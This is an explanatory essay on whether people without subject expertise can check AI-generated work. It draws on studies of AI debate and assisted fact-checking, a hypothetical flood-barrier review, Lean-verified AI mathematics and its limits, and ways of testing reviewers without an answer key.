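General reasoning ability might also help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned a chatbot and then answered again. Afterwards they took four tests of reasoning.

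Scores on a numeracy test had a correlation of 0.25 with accuracy on the main task and accounted for about 6% of the variation. The correlation was 0.15 for a test of logical deduction, and the other two tests, including one of resistance to tempting wrong answers, showed no clear relationship. Numeracy no longer predicted success when the researchers took other factors into account. But four questions measure ability only roughly, so the true relationship could be stronger.

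Skill at research looks more promising. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had people answer 48 questions in similar fields, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The ten who worked without AI help averaged 73%. The best two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen an AI system's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. With 48 questions each, ten equally able people would rarely get such different scores by luck alone.

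Some people may therefore be able to check a good deal of work in fields they don't know. It is unclear what the best two participants did differently. Training an AI model on their research records did not improve its accuracy. Participants' reports of medical or legal experience did not predict their success either, but this is only weak evidence against the value of subject knowledge, because the analysis compared a yes-or-no answer about experience with results across all four fields.

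### The case for assistance

Help from AI could make subject knowledge less necessary. In debate, a method that AI safety researchers proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. The hope is that each system will expose the other's false claims, so that the judge needs to follow the dispute but not to know the field.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI debate helps people judge claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. Of the 68 participants, half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time. Both the mainstream and the sceptical participants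 gained about seven percentage points from debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and the participants were not experts in them. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again brought no improvement. When the researchers combined the judgments of several people and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Unlike among the Python programmers, more confident judgments were more often right. Across several of the experiments, 61.3% of all judgments after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at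 least 75 out of 100.

An AI system can also help people check an output by writing a critique that points out possible flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites research in which people who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than they did unaided.

The best evidence that people and AI can do better together is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The researchers collected 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and labelled accurate or inaccurate by high-quality raters. Online workers without special training in fact-checking judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and an AI fact-checker judged 87.7% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

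The researchers therefore used the workers' votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, even though the AI was better than the workers on average. When workers also saw the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%.

None of these methods required anyone to learn the subject first, some worked within minutes, and they helped in very different tasks. For an organisation with more AI output than its specialists can read, that is a serious argument for investing in tools and using specialists only where the tools fall short.

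### How the earlier results have held up

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot did alone. The result seemed to show that non-experts could get reliable work out of a system that knew more than they did. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on exam-style questions of fact, people did worse when they talked to the chatbot for more than one turn. They suggested that people with the chatbot may have done better simply because they answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the others.

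A person who answers the questions she knows and accepts a chatbot's answers to the rest can outscore the chatbot without checking anything. Suppose she knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the chatbot gets 14 of those 20 and 60 of the other 80 right, for a total of 74. Her 20 correct answers plus the chatbot's 60 correct ones give her a score of 80. This advantage disappears as chatbots make fewer errors on questions people can answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few of their 192 participants could answer alone. With a chatbot's help, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot's own direct answers were right 75% of the time.

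The record on debate is also mixed. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates did not help judges in early experiments. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) extended this to debates between language models, which also helped weaker judges. In both studies, the judge's main disadvantage was not having the text. A judge who has never studied surgery lacks years of training, which a debater can't supply in a few quotations.

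The experiments with COVID-19 claims and scientific topics come closer to that problem, and debate still helped, but its advantage may be smaller than the headline figures suggest. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the debate group started at 41.3% accuracy and the single-adviser group at 51.3%, so the debate group had more room to improve. It finished at 57.6%, only about nine percentage points ahead of the single-adviser group, and guessing would give 50%. Jain and colleagues found that a one-round debate made no clear difference to workers' accuracy in fact-checking.

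McAleese and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, an AI critic meant to find faults in AI-written code. According to Jain and colleagues, it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that such critics help people find flaws but sometimes invent problems. A reviewer who can't recognise an invented problem will reject sound work, so a critic may lead her to raise more false alarms as well as catch more real errors.

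### Better judgment or more trust

When an AI system is usually right, its help can raise a person's accuracy just by making her trust it more. Hit and false-alarm rates can show whether her judgment has also improved. Few of the experiments report both rates, but they can be calculated for some by treating the AI's answer as the output and the person's disagreement as a flag.

| Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
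|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues: programmers judging assertions | 49% | 26% | 0.6 |
| Recchia and colleagues: non-experts after questioning a chatbot | 38% | 18% | 0.6 |
| Rahman and colleagues: judges before hearing a single adviser | 61% | 38% | 0.6 |
| The same judges afterwards | 37% | 16% | 0.7 |
| Jain and colleagues: fact-checkers without help, on the 280 hardest sentences for the AI | 62% | 29% | 0.9 |
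| Fact-checkers shown evidence only, on the same sentences | 64% | 21% | 1.2 |

Because the tasks differ in difficulty, results are best compared within a study. A single adviser made Rahman and colleagues' judges much less likely to disagree with a wrong answer, but also less likely to disagree with a right one. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, barely changed, so the adviser mainly made them more trusting. The evidence in Jain and colleagues' experiment improved judgment, because it reduced false alarms without reducing hits.

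What the assistant displays therefore strongly affects how well people catch its errors. When the fact-checkers saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence, they were right on about 85% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, up from 71% without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided workers on the sentences it had judged wrongly. The quotations helped people judge the sentences themselves, which they had less reason to do once they saw a verdict.

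Explanations can have the same effect. In the experiment with Python programmers, comments describing the assertions brought no overall improvement. Programmers were less accurate with low-quality comments than with accurate ones, and more confident than with no comments. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

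People may also search for evidence in a way that favours an answer they have already seen. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants saw an AI system's answer before they began their research. By the end they were more confident in that answer, even when it was wrong. Participants who received a list of AI-generated questions to investigate did no better, scoring 73% against 74% for those who didn't. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have worked.

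People can also score well with AI assistance yet do worse than the AI would have done alone. The breakdown of the dermatology study implies that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for physicians who used it. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to beat both only when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own.

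Human review could still be worthwhile if CORA's errors were dangerous and the physicians' own errors were mostly harmless. A hospital might then accept lower average accuracy to catch more of the dangerous errors, but it would need to measure how serious each kind of error was, which an accuracy score doesn't do.

### Whether assistance closes the gap

The mammogram experiment comes closest to a direct test of whether assistance makes non-experts as good as experts, because radiologists at every level received the same suggestions. There was almost no gap between experience levels when the suggestions were right but a large one when they were wrong, so the suggestions could replace experience only when there was no error to catch.

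Showing people evidence without a verdict may help more, but its value depends on how skilled they already are. Jain and colleagues later repeated their experiment with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. The workers' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, although some of the rise may be because better workers stayed in the pool. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than they were without help. Assistance can therefore narrow the gap between beginners and practised people either by improving beginners' accuracy or by reducing that of practised people.

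Practice may also explain part of the earlier success. Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% with unaided workers to 91.3% with workers who saw the evidence, but the group with evidence did its work after the unaided group. In the later round, overall accuracy with unaided workers was 90.3%.

An employer can test whether a tool replaces expertise by having specialists and generalists check the same mix of correct and incorrect AI outputs, with and without the tool. If both groups use the tool and the generalists catch nearly as many incorrect outputs as the specialists, without raising more false alarms, it has replaced some of the expertise. If the groups perform equally well on just the correct outputs, the tool has only hidden the difference between them.

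### From the experiment to the job

All these experiments depend on an answer key, which many jobs don't have. They also contain far more errors than most reviewers would see at work. Half of the recommendations in the trial with planted errors were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions.

Checking is much harder when errors are rare. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 assertions, of which 10 are faulty, and a reviewer has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the Python programmers. She flags about 5 of the faulty assertions and 257 of the sound ones, so only about one flag in 50 is correct. She would probably respond by flagging fewer assertions, which would reduce the false alarms but let more faults through.

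Researchers who plant errors may choose ones that are easier or harder to spot than those an AI system makes. The dermatology and fact-checking studies avoid this problem by using errors that AI systems really made. The study of assertions does too, but its errors came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make different mistakes.

The sessions are also short. Kaufman and colleagues limited each participant to ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose focus after that. A reviewer at work may have to check dozens in a day.

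## Deriving skills for open-ended tasks

Many jobs that lack an answer key are open-ended, with no fixed procedure and no agreed test of whether an answer is correct. Suppose a city at the mouth of a river asks an AI system how to protect against flooding from the sea. (The city and all its figures are invented.) The system writes a 60-page report recommending a barrier across the river mouth, with gates that stay open in normal weather and close before a storm. A civil engineer in the planning office, who has never designed a barrier, has to check the report. The city wants to know what skills she needs.

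### Where task analysis breaks down

In hierarchical task analysis, the analyst must check whether the listed operations describe the goal adequately. An experienced operator can answer that for the tank alarm. For the flood report, the analyst can list "check the height of the gates" and "check the cost", but nobody can say when the list is complete. Someone may later think of shipping, or of a housing estate the city plans to build on low ground.

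Deciding when to stop splitting an operation requires estimating the probability of failure, and therefore defining failure. The definition is clear when failure means that a tank runs dry, but engineers can disagree about what counts as failure in more open-ended tasks. One may call it prudent to plan for a storm with a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in any year, while another calls it reckless. Because of this disagreement, they will count different failures however long they watch the reviewer work, and her performance will be hard to score.

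Interviews have a different weakness. In the critical decision method, an interviewer asks an expert about a difficult case she remembers, but no one has long experience checking AI-written flood plans. David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with complex technology, call this the envisioned world problem. Analysts study current work to design future work, but the new technology changes the work. Flood planners today might describe spending months collecting data and rejecting weak options. If an AI system delivers a finished report in an hour, planners lose the chance to learn during those months why the weak options were weak.

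Analysts can partly work out which skills the new job requires by giving planners a prototype and a realistic report to check, much as in a simulation interview. But the planners will still be beginners at that job, and they will bring skills from their old one that their successors may lack.

Experts also know things that interviews don't bring out. In *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) say that experts leave such knowledge unrecorded mainly because writing it down doesn't seem worth the effort. Programmers document how to use their code but not how they debugged it, and doctors record diagnoses but not the hypotheses they rejected. AI systems still learn good and bad habits of reasoning from the traces people leave, and reviewers have no source to check these habits against. The paper proposes "knowledge objects", records that set out a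 piece of reasoning with its evidence and limits and show who has endorsed it.

If cost is the only obstacle, the city could pay its planners to write such records. But a planner who feels that a river model looks wrong may be unable to explain why.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

Parts of an open-ended task can still be easy to check. In *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, Osano (2026) distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer quickly without reconstructing it, from unbounded checks, which have no such shortcut. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line. Finding one takes some algebra, but checking one takes a single multiplication. If an AI system claims that (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a student who doesn't know how to find eigenvectors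 can still check the claim. She multiplies the matrix by the vector and gets (3, 3), which is three times the original vector, so the claim is correct.

Deciding whether an equation suits the situation is harder. Osano's example is growth that might be exponential or might level off (logistic growth). Suppose a lake holds 100 fish, and either of two equations might predict their number, P, after t years.

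| | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 0.1P | 0.1P(1 − P/1,000) |
| Solution | P = 100e^(0.1t) | P = 1,000 / (1 + 9e^(−0.1t)) |
| Fish after 10 years | 272 | 232 |
| Fish after 50 years | 14,841 | 943 |

A student can confirm that both equations were solved correctly by substituting each solution into its own equation. Substitution can't show which equation describes the lake, so she also needs to know something about fish.

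Osano claims that in such cases verification "collapses back into full competence", meaning that whoever checks the work needs essentially the competence to have done it, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Elsewhere Osano writes more cautiously that the ability to verify *can approach* the ability to construct. If the stronger claim is right, the city needs a reviewer who could have designed the barrier herself, and Bara's validation paradox applies to most open-ended work.

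### Does unbounded checking require full competence?

Osano argues for the claim but doesn't test it. The essay cites research showing that undergraduates can be poor judges of whether a proof is valid, and may go by its format and symbols instead of its logic. This is evidence that beginners check proofs badly, but it doesn't show that they must learn to write such proofs before they can check them well.

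Mathematicians sometimes verify proofs that they could not have found. An internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Nobody had managed to disprove the conjecture before, so if "full competence" means the ability to produce this output, Osano's claim is false.

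But those mathematicians could presumably write other proofs of a similar kind, so the claim may hold in a weaker form, that a checker needs experience of doing the same sort of work. The city's engineer would then need to have designed something comparable, but would not need to be able to design this barrier. The best two non-experts in Recchia and colleagues' study scored about 90% in fields they had not studied, which is some evidence against even the weaker form. However, they were answering separate questions with known answers, not checking a long argument.

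The claim is also more plausible for accepting an answer than for rejecting one. A single false step invalidates a proof as written, so a reader who can follow only 150 steps of a 200-step proof can reject it as soundly as a specialist if she finds a false step among them. To accept the proof, she would need some reason to trust the other 50 steps.

A direct test would give the same arguments, some with planted errors, to people who can construct that kind of argument and to people who have only studied how to check it. Osano treats the underlying question as open. He or she advises students to construct arguments before they delegate, and to delegate only what they can verify, but allows that the need to construct first may come from how universities have taught mathematics.

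### Describing constraints instead of steps

Nobody needs a procedure for choosing equations to see that a lake with food for 1,000 fish won't hold 14,841. That fact is a constraint, and it rules out the exponential equation as a 50-year forecast. Cognitive work analysis starts from constraints of this kind. Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed it in the 1980s at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, for complex workplaces where people may face situations that no procedure covers. Kim Vicente's 1999 textbook on the method divides it into five phases, which would put these questions to the flood review:

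1. **Work domain analysis:** What purposes, principles and physical facts limit any flood defence?
2. **Control task analysis:** What does someone have to decide, and in which situations?
3. **Strategies analysis:** In what different ways could a person reach each decision?
4. **Social organisation and cooperation analysis:** Which people and machines should do which parts?
5. **Worker competencies analysis:** What must each person be able to do?

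The first phase doesn't depend on any particular worker, tool or sequence of steps, so many of its findings still hold when the work changes. For example, river water has to go somewhere whether a planner or an AI system writes the report. The method therefore partly addresses the envisioned world problem, though the later phases still involve guesses about a job nobody has done yet.

The analyst describes the work domain in an abstraction hierarchy with five levels. Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it works. The gates, for example, are there to hold back the sea, and holding back the sea keeps homes dry.

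| Level | In the flood example | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Keep homes dry; keep the port open | Does the plan serve every purpose? |
| Abstract function | Water doesn't disappear; spending must stay within the budget; the law protects a salt marsh | Do the quantities balance, and does the plan respect the limits? |
| Generalised function | Hold back the sea; store or remove river water; let ships through | Does the plan provide every function? |
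| Physical function | Gates that close; pumps that move water | Can the equipment work fast enough? |
| Physical form | The height and position of the gates and quays | Do the dimensions fit the site? |

The questions show what the reviewer has to judge. For the competencies phase, analysts can use Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, which describes how people control their actions.

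| Behaviour | What guides it | In the flood review | How the city could develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Practised responses that need little conscious thought | Sees at a glance that a river flow is ten times too high | Long practice with real figures |
| Rule-based | A known rule for a familiar situation | "If a report gives a cost, find out what it leaves out" | Checklists and worked examples |
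| Knowledge-based | Reasoning from an understanding of how things work | Realises that closed gates will trap the river's own water | Study of hydraulics and practice on unfamiliar cases |

The same check can belong in different rows for different people. A barrier designer may have a rule about trapped river water, while the civil engineer has to work the problem out by reasoning. The city also cannot assume that a reviewer will reason whenever she needs to. She may follow the rule "if a report has clear structure, sources and calculations, approve it". That rule worked fairly well when only competent people could write such reports, but an AI system can give a bad report all three features.

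Cognitive work analysis has no strict procedure, so two analysts may find different constraints or miss the same one. Ordinary task analysis is still useful for the details. For instance, once the city knows that someone must check the water balance, an analyst can break that calculation into steps.

### Checking the barrier

In its report, the AI system proposes gates 5 metres high at a cost of $900 million. The city has $1 billion to spend. The law allows the gates to be shut for no more than 5% of the year, to keep the salt marsh tidal. The engineer derives four checks from these constraints.

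| Constraint | Calculation | Result | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gates must stand higher than the water | 3.6 m storm tide + 0.8 m sea-level rise + 0.4 m waves = 4.8 m | Pass | Which effects add to the storm tide |
| River water needs somewhere to go while the gates are shut | 400 m³ a second for 10 hours = 14.4 million m³; the basin behind the gates has room for 12 million m³ | Fail | Storms that raise the sea can also swell the river |
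| The plan must fit the budget | $900 million of $1 billion | Pass | Which costs the estimate leaves out |
| The gates must not stay shut too long | 12 closures of 10 hours = 120 hours, or 1.4% of the year | Pass | Which laws apply to the marsh |

Each calculation is a bounded check that a good school-leaver could do, but choosing the inputs is harder. The AI system's report also contains a water balance, but it uses the river's average flow of 150 cubic metres a second. At that rate, only 5.4 million cubic metres would collect behind the gates, and the basin would hold it easily. The engineer catches the error because she knows that heavy rain often comes with the storm. She needs to understand rivers to do this, but she doesn't need to know how to design a gate. A checklist could replace that understanding only if its author had thought of this case.

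She sends the report back. The AI system adds pumps that can remove 80 cubic metres a second, or 2.88 million cubic metres in ten hours, which is more than the excess of 2.4 million. The pumps cost $60 million and bring the total to $960 million. The revised plan passes all four checks.

### What the constraints leave open

The report compares three designs for a barrier and recommends the cheapest. It omits the option of raising the walls along the quays, which might satisfy the same constraints for $700 million. No calculation about the barrier would reveal this omission. The abstraction hierarchy helps somewhat, because the engineer can take a function such as "hold back the sea" and ask what else could perform it. She might think of walls, or go up a level and consider moving people out of the lowest district. But she can't be sure she has thought of everything, and an option she has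 never heard of won't occur to her.

Some choices would remain even with a complete list. Three hundred homes stand on the seaward side of the proposed barrier and would get no protection. Moving the barrier to include them would add $250 million, or about $833,000 per home, and would exceed the budget. The engineer can verify the number of homes and the extra cost. But the elected council should decide whether to find the money, compensate the owners, or leave them to take the risk, because that is a question of values. If she marks the plan "correct", she makes that decision for the council without anyone noticing. She needs the skill to recognise such a choice in the report and pass it on to the council.

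The request itself may also be wrong. The city asked about flooding from the sea, but suppose its records show that nine of its last eleven floods happened because heavy rain overwhelmed the drains. The barrier might have prevented only the other two. A reviewer who compares the report with the request will find that they match. To notice the problem, she has to know why the city asked, and to report it, she has to be willing to tell her superiors that they asked the wrong question.

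One person is unlikely to have all these abilities, so the city could use the fourth phase of cognitive work analysis to divide them up. The engineer could check the water balance, a lawyer the rules on the marsh, and someone from the drainage department the history of floods. Someone would still need to review the whole plan, because each specialist could approve their own part of a plan that is bad overall.

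### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, by contrast, a precise statement is normally either true or false, whatever the council thinks of it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

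A computer can check that the steps of a formal proof are valid, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone carelessly writes "every even *prime* greater than 2" in Lean. The computer will accept a proof, because no such number exists and so there can be no exception, but the proof will show nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

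Checking the statement usually involves much less reading. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release from August 2026, came with Lean proofs of all ten results. The written results filled 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reviewer who wants to know only whether the results are true can concentrate on the formal statements and the definitions behind them. She must also confirm that the proofs don't rely on extra axioms or on the placeholder that Lean allows for unfinished steps. This takes less time than refereeing a paper, but it requires the uncommon combination of being able to read Lean and knowing the field well enough to notice a missing condition.

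A formal proof also guarantees less about the accompanying paper than readers might assume. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write the false argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might conclude that the written one was sound. Yet a bounded check refutes the written proof, since at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the wrong factorisation gives −1.

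Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in a much more important case, the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids that OpenAI announced in September. At one point, the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. At another, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

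The mismatch hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or reuse parts of it have to check it themselves, which is slow. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Nearly two months later, mathematicians were still trying to follow the solution.

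Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, though better translation software might narrow the gap. Their result concerns the hardest cases, and a specialist can still compare one paper with one Lean proof. They did so themselves with ChatGPT's help, but describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

### Results without a formal proof

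More than half of the main results in the October release had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). To catch such an error in a research paper, a reader has to follow the argument around it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims.

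The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) reflect only the errors people had found after one day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help reviewers decide how suspicious to be, because a model that attempts thousands of hard problems has many chances to produce a convincing mistake.

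Specialists may be too few and too busy to check everything. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) recounts that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Expertise doesn't always help, either. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician says the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of proofs, acknowledges that such work is hard to verify without expert review.

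Specialists sometimes can't verify an AI's output because they don't have access to it. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, mathematicians outside the committee can't check it, however skilled they are.

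| What the reviewer has | What the computer has settled | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A formal statement and its Lean proof | The statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions used | Whether the statement says what was meant, and whether anyone added assumptions |
| A Lean proof and a written paper | The same | Whether the written argument is also correct |
| A written paper only | Nothing | Every step, the statement and the assumptions |
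| An announcement only | Nothing | Whether to wait |

### Passing every check

A Lean proof can establish that a result is true because its formal statement specifies exactly what has to hold. The city can't write such a statement for "the best way to protect us from floods". It could write a narrower definition, such as "the cheapest plan on this list that passes the four checks", and a computer could then prove which plan meets it. But the people who wrote the definition would already have decided which options to consider, what to protect and how much the 300 homes matter.

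Suppose the planning office lists twelve plans and the checks eliminate eight. The barrier is among the four that survive, and the checks give no reason to prefer it to the other three. Even if only one plan had survived, it would be the right one only if the list had included the right plan and the constraints were correct. The engineer can confidently reject a plan that breaks a constraint the city can't change. When a plan passes, she can sign a statement that it breaks none of the constraints she checked, and attach a list of those constraints. The city should change the form if it asks her to certify that the recommendation is correct.

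## Testing reviewers when the correct answer is unknown

Two engineers have applied to review the city's AI-written flood plans. The planning office could give both of them the same twenty plans and count how many faulty ones each flags, but somebody has to know which plans are faulty. If the city asks its most senior flood planner, it assumes that she can tell, and nobody has tested her either. If another expert tests her, the same problem applies to that expert. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that established correct answers are seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why those fields need experts. The experiments with physicians and programmers avoided this problem by using material with known correct answers.

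Many organisations will be tempted to use a checklist instead of a test. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for checking compliance with the AI Act, includes the question of whether overseers are "adequately trained to recognise these risks". An employer can answer yes without finding out whether the overseers can recognise the risks. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such checklists with empirical tests, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. These tests cost much more, and an employer may have to repeat them when the system or the staff change. The marking problem also affects them. If the bad outputs are unfair ones, for example, the researchers have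 to choose between definitions of fairness that cannot all be satisfied at once.

There are several ways to test a reviewer without a full answer key, but a bad reviewer can pass any of them.

### Planting errors

The city can test an applicant by planting an error in a plan. An engineer takes a plan that colleagues have already checked, replaces the river's storm flow with its average flow, and sees whether the applicant notices. The engineer needs to know only that this change is wrong, not which plan is best.

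These planted faults are called seeded errors. Mills developed the technique for software in 1972, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010). One member of a team planted errors in a program and another looked for them. The share of planted errors found also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If an applicant finds 8 of 10 planted faults in a plan, along with 12 real ones, she has presumably found about 80% of the real faults too. The plan would then have about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real faults, with three still to find.

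The estimate of how many faults remain is right only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If a reviewer has found 12 real faults and those are just 40% of the total, there are 30, and 18 remain. People tend to plant faults that are simple to define. Estimates of this kind have worked for errors that are easy to find and failed for difficult ones.

The choice of planted defects can also determine whether a reviewer appears to perform well. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), inspectors used a new method to look for planted defects in the security requirements of web applications. They found 60% overall, but the rate varied greatly by defect type.

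| Planted defect | Share found |
|---|---|
| Something missing | 92.4% |
| Inconsistency | 60.5% |
| Ambiguity | 45.2% |
| Incorrect fact | 42.6% |

An examiner would have thought these inspectors excellent if the planted errors had all been omissions, and poor if they had all been incorrect facts.

Software testers can use mutation testing to avoid choosing each fault by hand. They make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and count how many of the altered copies their tests catch. The city could do the same by changing one number in each of fifty plans. However, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains that mutation testing assumes that whatever catches simple errors will also catch complex ones. A reviewer who spots every misplaced decimal point may still fail to see that the barrier is the wrong project.

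False alarms are harder to score. When the applicant flags something that nobody planted, she may be wrong, or she may have found a real fault that the earlier checkers missed. For the refund function, running a test would show whether she is right. If she objects that the flood plan should prepare for a worse storm, nobody can mark her right or wrong. Planted errors can therefore measure a reviewer's hit rate in open-ended work, but they can't reliably measure her false-alarm rate.

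Nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of. The city can make its test more realistic by collecting faults that reviewers missed and someone discovered later, but that collection can't include faults nobody has found yet.

### Comparing experts with one another

The city could instead see whether the applicants reach the same verdicts as experienced reviewers. Some of the best evidence on how often expert reviewers agree comes from NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

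| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49% | 51% |

Committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 rate, would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed less often, but their kappa was only about 0.34. They agreed on most papers mainly because both rejected most papers. When one committee accepted a paper, the other also accepted it about half the time.

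Much of the disagreement came from reviewers' personal opinions. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers saw in it, the reviewer's general severity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation that remained after they removed severity.

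After the 2021 experiment, the organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, members said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. An applicant who disagrees with an experienced reviewer may therefore be a worse reviewer or a better one, or the case may have no clear answer.

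Asking more people doesn't always help. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. Likewise, three engineers could all approve a plan for the city that three others would all reject. The committees also disagreed about what to escalate. One flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

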